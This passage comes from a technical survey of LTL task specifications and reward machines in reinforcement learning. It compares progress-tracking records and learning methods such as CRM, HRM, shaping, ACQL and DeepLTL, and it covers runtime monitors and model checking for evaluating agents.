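An automaton state can record progress on a formula, and so can the remaining formula, without any automaton. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) proposes a third kind of record, which keeps a separate value for every part of the formula. In the paper's example, an agent has to collect key A and key B in either order. If a and b stand for picking up key A and key B, the formula is F a ∧ F b.

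The formula has five parts: F a ∧ F b, F a, F b, a and b. For each part and each step of the run, the tracker stores *true* if the part is true at that step whatever happens later, *false* if it is false whatever happens later, and *open* otherwise. It updates these values, including those for earlier steps, as new labels arrive. When the run ends, it replaces each remaining *open* with *true* or *false*.

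The table shows all three records for a run that finds key A, then key B, and then takes one more step. The last column lists the tracker's values for F a, F b and the whole formula, as they apply to step 0.

| Step | Label | Automaton state | Remaining formula | Values for F a, F b, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | no keys | F a ∧ F b | open, open, open |
| 1 | {a} | key A only | F b | true, open, open |
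| 2 | {} | key A only | F b | true, open, open |
| 3 | {b} | both keys | true | true, true, true |
| 4 | {} | both keys | true | true, true, true |

In this example, each of the four automaton states corresponds to one remaining formula, so the state and the formula carry the same information. But a reader can tell from F b what the agent still has to do, whereas a state numbered "2" means nothing without the diagram. Abate and colleagues label each automaton state with its remaining formula, so a log can show both where the agent is in the automaton and what it still has to achieve.

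After step 3, neither of these records shows which key came first, unless the reader also has the log of earlier steps. The tracker's current values do show the order. For a they are false, true, false, false, false, and for b they are false, false, false, true, false. Brindise and colleagues argue that automata and progression both hide such details by combining everything into a single record. For another formula, G(α → X β), they compare a 4-state automaton to a tracker with up to 3⁵ (243) possible combinations of values at each step.

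They also propose a shorter version, called a signature, which merges consecutive equal values, so that false, false, true becomes false, true. This allows runs to be compared by what happened in them, regardless of exact timing. But each part of the formula is merged separately, so the signature can lose the order of events in different parts. In the run above, a and b both shorten to false, true, false. F a, F b and the whole formula each shorten to true, false, because a and b are both false at the last step. If the agent finds key B first and key A second, and again takes one more step, the final signature is the same. The two orders can be told apart only if the run stops as soon as the agent has both keys, or if an evaluator saves the signatures from earlier steps.

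The tracker also stores more than the automaton, keeping 25 values for this five-step run instead of a single current state. Its total work grows with the square of the run's length because each update goes back over the earlier steps. Brindise and colleagues show how to use the stored values as the state of a reward machine, for example to reward an agent for completing a task in a new way. They did not run learning experiments. Because the state grows with every step, it would make the product MDP very large.

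These records also differ in how soon they show failure. All three depend only on the labels, so they miss any failure that no proposition describes, such as the door that locks behind the agent in the coffee task. Bacchus and Kabanza give a similar example, in which a plan uses up a resource that it needs later. Progression can also miss failures that follow from logic alone. F(c ∧ ¬c) can never be satisfied, but progression returns the same formula at every step and never reaches false. When progression does reach false, the original formula can no longer be satisfied. Bacchus and Kabanza accept the missed cases because each step takes time proportional to the length of the current formula.

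The live tracker can be slow to report failure even on the coffee task. In the published pseudocode for "until", when a decoration breaks, the value for that step becomes *false*, but the values for earlier steps stay *open* until the run ends. The value for step 0, which is the result for the whole task, therefore stays *open* even though the task can no longer succeed. The paper's definition allows this because it permits *open* whenever the algorithm has not settled a case, but the four-state automaton would have rejected the run immediately.

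### Tasks that never end

No finite run can show whether an agent has satisfied a task such as "visit the mail room again and again, forever", so the automaton needs a different acceptance condition. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes the main options, all of which depend on which transitions the automaton takes infinitely often.

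A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting transitions, and it accepts a run that takes at least one of them infinitely often. The automaton for G F m needs only one state, with a loop that is accepting whenever the label contains m.

A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and some transition in G infinitely often. F G m needs only one pair, where B contains the transitions without m and G contains those with m. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula, including F G m, which no deterministic Büchi automaton can express.

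A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton gets the same power from a small amount of guessing. It has a first part with no accepting transitions and a second part that is deterministic, and a run may jump from the first to the second. For F G m, the run stays in the first part until it jumps, which amounts to guessing that the agent will stay in the mail room from then on. The second part checks this at every step, and if the agent leaves the mail room even once after the jump, the automaton rejects the run.

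Learning algorithms favour limit-deterministic automata because they are easier to turn into a reward. Hahn and colleagues use a two-by-two grid to show what can go wrong with Rabin pairs. The agent starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells are good, the opposite corner is bad, and the task is to settle permanently in either good cell without ever entering the bad one. At each step the agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise. The agent always succeeds if it goes once and then rests.

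The Rabin automaton for this task has one pair for each good cell, and an earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues made a separate reward function from each pair. An agent rewarded in only one good cell has a reason to leave the other, at the risk of entering the bad cell. Its best chance of settling in the rewarded cell is 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other. With p = 0.5, both are two-thirds, although the task can be achieved with certainty. A Büchi automaton has only one set of accepting transitions, so the programmer doesn't have to choose a pair in advance. The reward still needs careful design, since an agent may prefer frequent accepting transitions to guaranteed ones.

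In a general nondeterministic automaton, the right guess may depend on the future. These methods use limit-deterministic automata instead and make the jump an extra action for the agent. Abate and colleagues note that this does not make the best policy any worse. Not every limit-deterministic automaton has this property, but certain standard translations guarantee it.

The jump makes auditing harder because the same trace can lead to different machine states depending on when the agent jumped. An auditor therefore needs a log of the jumps as well as the trace, and the agent now chooses part of the progress record.

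The remaining formula is also a weaker record of progress when the task is endless. G F m progresses to an equivalent formula after every label, whether the agent visits the mail room daily or never. Abate and colleagues therefore add a second formula to each state's description to track the current round of the repeated goal, in this case F m. When the second formula progresses to true, the automaton signals acceptance and the formula starts again. It shows what the agent still has to do in the current round, but the state does not show how many rounds the agent has completed.

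Another approach uses the simpler methods for finite traces. The logic LTLf+ describes an infinite trace through LTLf formulas about its finite beginnings, for instance by requiring that infinitely many of them satisfy a formula. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows how to translate every LTL formula into LTLf+. The resulting automaton is deterministic, so no guess is needed, but its size can be doubly exponential.

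### What a finite run can settle

Any evaluator sees only finitely many steps, so we need to know which formulas those steps can show to be true or false. The classes below are for infinite traces. Under LTLf, the end of the trace determines whether each formula is true or false.

| Class | Defining property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable within a fixed horizon | A number of steps, known in advance, settles the formula on every trace | c ∨ X c ∨ X X c: coffee at one of the first three positions |
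| Safety | Every violation shows up after finitely many steps | G ¬d: never break a decoration |
| Guarantee | Every success shows up after finitely many steps | F c: eventually get coffee |
| Recurrence | A guarantee formula comes true infinitely often | G F m: visit the mail room again and again |

A finite run can refute G ¬d but never confirm it, because the agent might break a decoration on the next step. F c is the reverse, since a finite run can confirm it but never refute it. Neither formula has a fixed horizon, because the decisive step could come at any time. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute G F m, because the number of visits so far doesn't determine whether the agent will keep returning. The same is true of F G m, which belongs to a further class, persistence, in which a safety formula holds from some point on.

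The coffee formula is a guarantee because delivering the coffee satisfies it, whatever happens afterwards. Breaking a decoration before delivery permanently violates it, but the formula is not a safety formula, since an agent can also fail by wandering forever without taking a step that rules out success. The class is easy to recognise in this example, but not in general. Bacchus and Kabanza cite a proof that deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on all formulas.

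A formula's class limits which methods will work on it. LTL2Action, which trains a single policy to take formulas as input, gives its reward when the formula has progressed to true, so it handles only guarantee formulas. The class also determines which verdicts a monitor can reach and whether a learner can have a PAC guarantee, meaning that after a bounded number of samples its policy is, with high probability, close to optimal.

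## How do learners use the exposed states, and how much does it help?

Any standard learning algorithm can work on the product MDP. An agent that has the whole machine, and not only its current state, can also compute what a label would have led to in any other machine state, without trying it. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this to generate extra experience, divide the task among sub-policies and shape the reward. Later work feeds the structure of the automaton into neural networks.

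### Learning one machine state at a time

The simplest method is Q-learning on the product MDP. For the coffee task, it keeps one estimate for each combination of 108 cells, two working machine states and four moves, 864 in all. When action a leads from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with reward r, the algorithm moves the estimate Q(s, u, a) part of the way towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent ends up with an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every pair.

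The weakness of this method is that each move updates only one estimate. An agent that has walked to the office a hundred times without coffee has learned nothing about walking there with coffee, because having coffee puts it in a different machine state, which has its own estimates.

### Replaying each step in every machine state

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM, fixes this. After each move, the algorithm runs the observed label through the machine from every working state and learns from all the results. Suppose the agent steps down from (4, 5) to the office at (4, 4) without coffee. CRM produces two experiences from this one move:

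| Experience | Machine state before | Reward | Machine state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | u₀ (no coffee yet) | 0 | u₀ |
| Counterfactual | u₁ (has coffee) | 1 | delivered |

If the estimate for stepping down with coffee was 0 and the algorithm moves estimates halfway to their targets, this one step raises it to 0.5. The agent may already have learned the way to the office by the time it first finds coffee.

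CRM needs an algorithm that can learn from actions a different policy chose (an off-policy algorithm), such as Q-learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy. The counterfactual experiences are as valid as real ones because the probability of moving from s to s′ doesn't depend on the machine state.

This assumption about the environment can fail. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with tasks whose dynamics change between phases. Suppose a robot walks more slowly with a full cup, and the environment state doesn't record the cup. A step the robot took empty-handed is then a false sample for u₁. The paper's method leaves counterfactual updates off by default. With them on, a wrong guess about the current phase trains the agent on samples from the wrong dynamics.

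An earlier version of CRM, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate value function for each machine state. If the values are stored in a table, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In one test, CRM needed 3 layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's networks, which each had 6 layers of 64 units.

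The same idea works for tasks with deadlines. *About Time* replays each step with different clock readings and delays. With this replay, its Q-learning agents earned higher returns and finished sooner on a taxi task and a frozen-lake task.

### One sub-policy per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) trains a separate sub-policy for each transition in the machine. The machine for coffee and mail in either order has nine transitions, five that lead to a new state and four that stay in the same one. Each sub-policy receives a bonus when it triggers its own transition, and a higher-level policy chooses which sub-policy to run next. From u₀, the higher-level policy can learn to go for the coffee or the mail first, depending on which is nearer. Every step trains all the sub-policies, as in CRM.

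HRM often learns quickly, but it can settle on a policy that isn't optimal. Suppose the office has two coffee machines. One is 3 moves from the agent and 9 from the office, and the other is 5 moves from the agent and 3 from the office. The best route uses the second machine and takes 8 moves, for a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. But the "get coffee" sub-policy goes to the first machine because it earns its bonus sooner there, so the whole trip takes 12 moves, for a return of about 0.31. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it can choose the "get coffee" sub-policy but not which machine that sub-policy uses.

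### Shaping the reward

The coffee task pays nothing until the delivery, so an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Potential-based shaping adds a bonus to every step. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and the agent receives

r + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any label, compute the best return from each machine state, and use the negative of that return as the potential. The method needs a simple reward machine because it has no access to environment states or actions.

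For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the best return from u₁ is 1, since a single label ends the task. From u₀ it is 0.9, since the reward comes one step later. The potentials are therefore −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for both terminal states, which gives these rewards:

| Event | Original reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change while waiting for coffee | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gets coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
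| No change while carrying coffee | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delivers coffee | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Breaks a decoration before getting coffee | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration while carrying coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent now earns 0.9 or 1 for an irrecoverable failure, which looks like a mistake. It does no harm to the optimal policy, because the bonuses cancel out over a run. Each potential enters the discounted sum twice, once with a plus sign as the next state and once with a minus sign as the current state. Only the first and last potentials remain. The last one is 0 if the task has ended, and discounting shrinks it to nothing if the run never ends. Every run therefore gains exactly 0.9 in total:

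- An agent that breaks a decoration on its first move gets 0.9 at once.
- An agent that waits forever gets 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + …, which adds up to 0.9.
- The four-move delivery gets 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 1.458 = 1.629, which is 0.9 more than its original return of 0.729.

Adding the same amount to every run can't change which policy is best. Giving the broken decoration a lower potential would make the total bonus depend on how the run ended, so the best policy could change.

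These step rewards will mislead an evaluator who reads them as progress. Getting the coffee is the only progress before the delivery, and it earns less than standing still. Adding up the rewards without discounting is even more misleading, since an agent that wanders for 100 steps without finding coffee collects 9, while the four-move delivery collects 2.2. Reversing the signs of the potentials would leave the optimal policies unchanged, but waiting and breakages would give negative rewards and the delivery would give 0. It is safer to log the original reward and the machine state separately from the shaped reward.

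The guarantee also covers only the best policy and does not ensure that an agent will find it. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find and remember an invisible path across a grid, where a step off the path sent them back to the start. Agents with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path did not change the optimal policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it, but the success rate fell to 0% for every type of network. This penalty was not potential-based, but the 2022 benchmarks showed that potential-based shaping can also make learning worse.

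### The benchmarks of 2022

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in four environments in the 2022 journal version of their paper. In the office gridworld, agents learned four tasks in rotation: deliver coffee, deliver mail, patrol A to D, and deliver both coffee and mail, always without breaking a decoration. Across 60 trials, CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning on the product MDP. HRM learned faster at first but converged to worse policies. When the agents learned only the coffee-and-mail task, CRM's lead over plain Q-learning was smaller.

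The second environment was a grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten crafting tasks such as getting iron and wood in either order and then using a factory to make a bridge. The researchers ran six trials on each of ten random maps. Rewards were rarer than in the office environment, and plain Q-learning made almost no progress. In the two grid environments, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM but not HRM, and the researchers could not explain why it didn't help HRM.

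In water world, the agent moves around a box of bouncing coloured balls and has to touch them in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the agents used neural networks. CRM again learned the best policies, both across ten tasks and on a single hard task. Shaping made every method worse on the ten tasks. Overall, it helped in discrete environments but not in continuous ones.

The last environment, HalfCheetah, is a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, it had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as many times as it could. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps and HRM about 6, averaged over 20 runs. HRM's sub-policies ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while CRM learned to brake before the turn. A standard algorithm for continuous control, trained on the product MDP for 30 million steps, did no better than random.

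The researchers designed the second HalfCheetah task to suit HRM. The robot had to pass four markers and earned a reward only for reaching a fifth. HRM reached it in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. Counterfactual experiences help if a step would have earned a reward in some other machine state, which happens constantly when the robot runs back and forth. But in the second task, a robot that never gets near the last marker earns no reward in any machine state.

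How far HRM falls short of the best policy depends on the measure. If the best policy takes 100 steps and HRM takes 104, HRM's discounted return is 66% of the best with γ = 0.9 and 41% with γ = 0.8, but its reward per step is 96% of the best for both values of γ. The researchers reported reward per step for this reason.

CRM and HRM also need more computing, since they make several updates for each step. These are the average training times:

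| Setting | Product MDP only | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

The algorithms replay each step in every machine state of every task, so the extra computation is greatest when there are many tasks. It is worthwhile if real steps are slow or expensive, as on a physical robot, but less clearly so in a fast simulator.

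### Goals and safety conditions from the automaton

Later experiments on simulated robots were much less favourable to CRM. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses the automaton to work out, for each automaton state, the subgoals that would make progress and the condition that must hold to avoid failure. For an agent waiting for coffee, the subgoal is to reach the coffee machine and the condition is that no decoration breaks. The policy receives the current subgoals as part of its input.

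This lets the agent use hindsight experience replay (HER), which relabels a failed run as if the place the agent reached had been its goal, so the agent learns something from almost every run. The agent also learns a separate estimate of the worst safety value that the rest of the run will reach. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward among those it predicts to be safe.

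Manganaris and colleagues tested their method, ACQL, on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant", with five LTL tasks each. The baselines were CRM with shaping and the Logical Options Framework, a hierarchical method that learns one policy per subgoal. These are the success rates for the ant after 5 million training steps, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | CRM with shaping |
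|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Reach two goals in either order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| Reach a goal, always avoiding a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Loop between two goals, always avoiding a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

On the point mass, ACQL reached two goals in order in 83.8% of episodes, against 98.8% for the Logical Options Framework, but ACQL did far better on every task with a region to avoid. A policy it learned in simulation also ran successfully on a real robot arm in a storage cabinet.

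The near-zero results for CRM probably understate its ability, because the environments are continuous and the baseline included shaping, which had not helped in such environments in 2022. Still, other results from the same paper suggest that the automaton alone helps little here. Without HER, ACQL's average success rate on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9% across the three robots. CRM with shaping averaged about 6% on the same tasks. Most of the gain came from combining the automaton with HER, which supplies more frequent rewards. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines the two directly by creating counterfactual copies of each run and then applying HER to all of them.

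### Policies that take the task as an input

All these agents learn one task or a fixed set of tasks, and have to train again if the specification changes. Other work trains a single policy that takes the specification as an input and can follow formulas it was not trained on.

LTL2Action, the earliest of these methods, gives the policy an encoding of the remaining formula. GCRL-LTL trains a policy to reach each proposition separately and searches the automaton for a good order in which to reach them. It considers one subgoal at a time, so it is short-sighted in the same way as HRM.

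*DeepLTL* (2024) looks further ahead by finding the paths through the automaton that satisfy the formula and turning each into a list of things to reach and avoid. For the coffee task, the list is "reach coffee while avoiding decorations, then reach the office while avoiding decorations". The policy trains on random lists. When the software gets a new formula, it picks the list with the highest predicted value from the current state and runs the policy on it.

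The paper tests the methods on 16 complex formulas in three environments: a grid of letters, a robot among coloured zones, and a plane with overlapping regions. Success rates average 96% for DeepLTL, 80% for GCRL-LTL and 61% for LTL2Action. GCRL-LTL's short-sightedness is clearest on a letter task that both it and DeepLTL always completed, where GCRL-LTL needed 25.6 steps on average and DeepLTL needed 9.5.

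A log of the chosen lists gives an evaluator a readable plan for each moment of a run. The log can be incomplete, though, because DeepLTL drops an item from the "avoid" part if its value estimates suggest that the item would do little damage. High success rates can also hide a poor safety record. *SpecRLBench* (2026) measured a violation rate of 0.37 for DeepLTL on one family of recurring tasks in the letter grid, compared with 0.03 for a newer method, GenZ-LTL.

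DeepLTL also has to build the whole automaton and list its paths before the first action, which becomes impossible for large formulas. Abate and colleagues avoid this with their automata whose states carry the remaining formula. Their method, SemLTL, converts that formula into numbers for the policy. One of these numbers, trueness, roughly measures how easy the formula is to satisfy. "Eventually red, and eventually yellow for good" has a trueness of 0.25. After the agent reaches red, the remaining formula has a trueness of 0.5, and the increase gives the policy a sign that red is worth reaching.

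Trueness covers only the next event, so SemLTL adds features for what will matter afterwards. In one test, the agent has to pick up a parcel and then a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. Each tool is in a different room, both rooms contain parcels, and one-way conveyor belts prevent the agent from going back. A policy given only "get a parcel" has no basis for choosing a room, so it succeeds at most half the time. SemLTL learned to choose the correct room.

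| Task family | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, small tasks | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| Letters, large avoidance tasks | 1,072 | 12% | no action in 10 minutes | 91% |
| Zones, small tasks | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| Zones, large avoidance tasks | 1,162 | 39% | no action in 10 minutes | 79% |

On these tasks, LTL2Action and SemLTL track the same remaining formula, but LTL2Action succeeds 12% of the time and SemLTL 91%, only because they encode the formula differently for the policy. Good behaviour therefore requires both a correct record of progress and a network that can use it. Trueness is also a poor guide for human readers. The contradictory task "eventually red and never red" has a trueness of 0.25, the same as the achievable task above.

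Other recent work also focuses on the encoding. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) gives the policy each automaton transition as a Boolean formula, whereas DeepLTL uses an unstructured set of labels. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, train the formula encoder directly on rewards and report success rates 15% to 45% higher on unseen manipulation tasks.

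### Letting the automaton rank runs

A formula doesn't specify how much reward each stage should earn, and a poor choice can encourage the wrong behaviour. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing these values by using the automaton only to decide which of two runs got further. The ranking depends mainly on how many subgoals each run completed in the right order, and distance to the next subgoal breaks ties. A neural network then learns a reward function that agrees with these rankings, and the agent trains on that function. The procedure resembles training from human preferences, with the automaton replacing the human judges.

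The tests covered four gridworlds, a hill-driving task and a simulated warehouse robot. The baselines included a hand-written reward and a reward machine that gave a reward of 1 for each correct transition and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The version of RLAF that keeps updating its reward function learned most efficiently in two of the gridworlds, and RLAF was competitive in the other two. RLAF beat all the baselines on the hill and warehouse tasks. But the rankings use the distance to the next subgoal, which the reward machine did not use, so part of the advantage may come from this extra information rather than from preferences.

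Alinejad and colleagues also tested a second way of scoring runs, which adds up the value of each automaton transition, estimated from an agent trained earlier. They took 200 partial runs of a dungeon game and had a trained policy continue each one. The policy finished the game 94% of the time from runs with above-median scores and 73% of the time from the rest. The score therefore reflects how promising a position is, at least in this small game.

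The method is harder to audit than an ordinary reward machine. The automaton still records progress, but a neural network now computes the reward, so nobody can recompute it from the trace and a table of transitions.

### Learning without the automaton

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use the automaton during training. One network, the predictor, reads the run so far and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions using the predictor's internal features in place of a machine state. Training only requires a way to check whether a finished run satisfied the specification.

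On a simulated four-legged robot that had to visit landmarks repeatedly and avoid collisions, the new method earned an average reward of 0.091. Two methods with access to the automaton, CyclER and LCER, earned 0.072 and 0.057. The baselines' results varied a lot between training runs, which makes the ranking less certain. The actor-predictor was also the slowest to learn, because it had neither the machine state nor shaped rewards.

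The difference was larger on a task that required completing one errand n times, then another errand exactly n times, with n as high as possible. No finite automaton can express this task. Four of five training runs reached n = 9, and the fifth stayed at n = 1. CyclER reached only n = 2, using a 137-state automaton that could count to 15.

Brozovich and colleagues prove that the predictor's features can replace the machine state, but only if different machine states always lead to clearly different chances of success. This condition often fails in practice. For example, an agent that has learned to deliver coffee every time has a chance of success near 1 both before and after it gets the coffee, so the predicted probability can't distinguish the two states.

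They also trained a simple classifier to recover the machine state from the features, to test whether the features contain it. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time on the robot tasks and 94% of the time on the counting task. This is probably accurate enough for the learner, but it is less reliable for an auditor than a declared state, because an error rate of 0.4% means two or three wrong entries in a typical 675-step episode, with nothing in the log to mark them. The classifier also had to learn from examples labelled with the correct machine state, so reading progress this way still requires an automaton to produce the labels.

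## What can an evaluator check against the declared specification?

An evaluator can check the declared specification itself, or check a single run or a trained policy against it. Many faults in a specification are visible in the machine or formula alone. Checking a run requires a log of its labels, and checking a policy requires either a model of the environment or many sampled runs.

### Checking the specification

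The most basic check is whether an agent can complete the task. Software follows every transition in the reward machine from u₀ and checks whether it can reach an accepting state. Searching backwards from the accepting states identifies dead ends, which are the states the search never reaches. For example, a programmer might add a state for coffee that has gone cold but forget the transition that sends the agent back for a fresh cup. The log of an agent stuck there would show an unfinished task rather than a failed one. The backward search would identify the new state as a dead end, so the programmer could find the mistake before training.

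Software can detect some faults only if it also has a map of the environment. Suppose the programmer writes the delivery condition as "*coffee* and *office*", meaning "bring the coffee to the office". A search of the machine alone finds a path to acceptance, because a label could contain both propositions. But no cell in the office building is both a coffee machine and the office, so no agent can finish. A search of the product MDP finds this fault. It also finds the problem with the door that locks behind an agent without coffee. The machine state u₀ has a path to acceptance, but the pair of u₀ and a cell behind the door does not. These searches need a map of which moves are possible, but not the probabilities of those moves.

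For an endless task, the software looks for an accepting end component, because reaching an accepting state once is not enough. An accepting end component is a set of product states where the agent can stay forever, moving between all of them, while satisfying the acceptance condition. In the petrol-station task from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, a car must visit the station exactly once. The product has five end components, and the only accepting one is where the car has made its visit and never goes back.

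An evaluator who has both a machine and a formula can also check whether they agree. Take the coffee machine and a looser formula that someone might write for the same task:

F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d

In words, the agent eventually gets coffee and reaches the office then or later, and it never breaks a decoration. The software feeds the same labels to both, starting from u₀ and the whole formula, and records every pair of machine state and remaining formula that it can reach. It then looks for pairs in which one side counts the task as done and the other does not. The search finds six pairs:

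| Shortest trace | Machine state | Remaining formula | Machine accepts? | Formula true if the run ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | u₀ | F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d | no | no |
| {c} | u₁ | F o ∧ G ¬d | no | no |
| {c}, {o} | delivered | G ¬d | yes | yes |
| {d} | decoration broken | false | no | no |
| {c, o} | u₁ | G ¬d | no | **yes** |
| {c}, {o}, {d} | delivered | false | **yes** | no |

The machine and the formula disagree in the last two rows, and each row includes a trace that a person can read. On the trace coffee, office, decoration, the machine gives a reward of 1 for the delivery and stops processing the trace, while the formula still forbids breaking the decoration afterward. When a single label contains both coffee and office, the formula then requires only that no decorations be broken, while the machine moves only to u₁ and still requires another office visit.

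Whether the disagreements matter depends on the environment. If every episode ends at the delivery and no cell has both labels, neither trace can occur, so the two specifications agree on every possible run. If the agent is a robot that keeps moving after the delivery, somebody has to decide whether a decoration it breaks on the way back counts. The longer coffee formula agrees with the machine on both traces because it compiled to the same states and transitions.

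This check takes little compute for small specifications, since the number of state pairs is at most the number of machine states times the number of automaton states. It needs two independent statements of the task. If a program compiled the machine from the formula, agreement shows only that the compiler worked. If one person wrote both from the same misunderstanding, the two will agree but both be wrong. These searches also miss a formula that is true only because its condition never arises, such as a rule about deliveries in a run with no deliveries.

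### Replaying a run

To check a run, the evaluator feeds its log to a monitor one label at a time. This is much easier than checking everything a system could do. As Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart explain in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), a monitor only has to check whether one trace is permitted, and it can be used on a system whose internals are hidden.

The log is finite, while LTL formulas describe infinite traces. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

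- *satisfied* if every continuation of the log satisfies the formula;
- *violated* if no continuation does;
- *undecided* otherwise.

A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report an unfinished task as either a success or a failure. Donnelly and colleagues use four verdicts, two of which are for undecided cases.

Here is how the verdicts develop for four formulas on a run that delivers the coffee and then breaks a decoration:

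| Step | Label | Longer coffee formula | F c | G ¬d | G F c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | {c} | undecided | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | {} | undecided | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | {o} | satisfied | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | {d} | satisfied | satisfied | violated | undecided |

The last three columns reflect the formulas' classes. From a finite log, an evaluator can confirm but not refute the guarantee formula F c, refute but not confirm the safety formula G ¬d, and neither confirm nor refute the recurrence formula G F c. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example of a property that no monitor can check: a drone must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

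On infinite traces, the looser coffee formula is neither a safety formula nor a guarantee, but a monitor for it is still useful because it can detect a violation as soon as a decoration breaks. Bauer and colleagues show that other properties outside these two classes are also worth monitoring.

A monitor's verdict of *satisfied* or *violated* is final. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) explains that the states with these verdicts are traps, which the monitor never leaves. A correctly built monitor also reports each verdict at the earliest possible step, so the agent broke the rule at the step where *violated* first appears, which is step 4 in the table.

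To find where progress stopped, an evaluator needs the machine state as well as the verdict. Suppose an agent gets coffee at step 5 and wanders until the log ends at step 200. The verdict is *undecided* throughout, but the machine state last changed at step 5, so the evaluator knows that the agent picked up the coffee but had not delivered it when the log ended. Under LTLf, which treats the end of the log as the end of the task, the same run fails, so the evaluator has to know whether the episode ended at step 200 or only the recording stopped.

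Bauer and colleagues warn against inferring from a long log that an agent will repeat a behavior forever, even if it has already circled between the corridor and the mail room a thousand times. A log usually contains only some of the system's variables, so two moments that look identical in the log may differ in something unrecorded, such as battery charge.

Monitors, like other deterministic automata for LTL, can grow doubly exponentially (*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, 2025). But almost all the monitors that Bauer and colleagues built for a collection of commonly used specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. Evaluators can also have good reason to trust the underlying logic, because *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) proves that formula progression gives correct three-valued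 verdicts, with all proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Even a correct monitor can give a wrong verdict if the labels in the log are wrong.

### Computing a policy's satisfaction probability

A policy may satisfy the specification in one run by luck, so an evaluator also wants to know how often it does so. If the environment's transition probabilities are known, probabilistic model checking can compute the probability that the policy satisfies the specification.

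Suppose the agent has its coffee and is standing beside the office on a slippery floor, with a decoration nearby. Its policy is to step towards the office. The step succeeds with probability 0.8, leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.15, and slides it into the decoration with probability 0.05. If x is the probability that the agent eventually delivers the coffee, then

x = 0.8 · 1 + 0.15 · x + 0.05 · 0,

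which gives x = 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. A model checker does the same for a whole task. It writes one equation for each pair of environment state and machine state, assigns 1 to accepting states and 0 to states from which the policy can never reach acceptance, and solves the equations together. The coffee task needs at most 216 equations, one for each combination of 108 cells and two working machine states.

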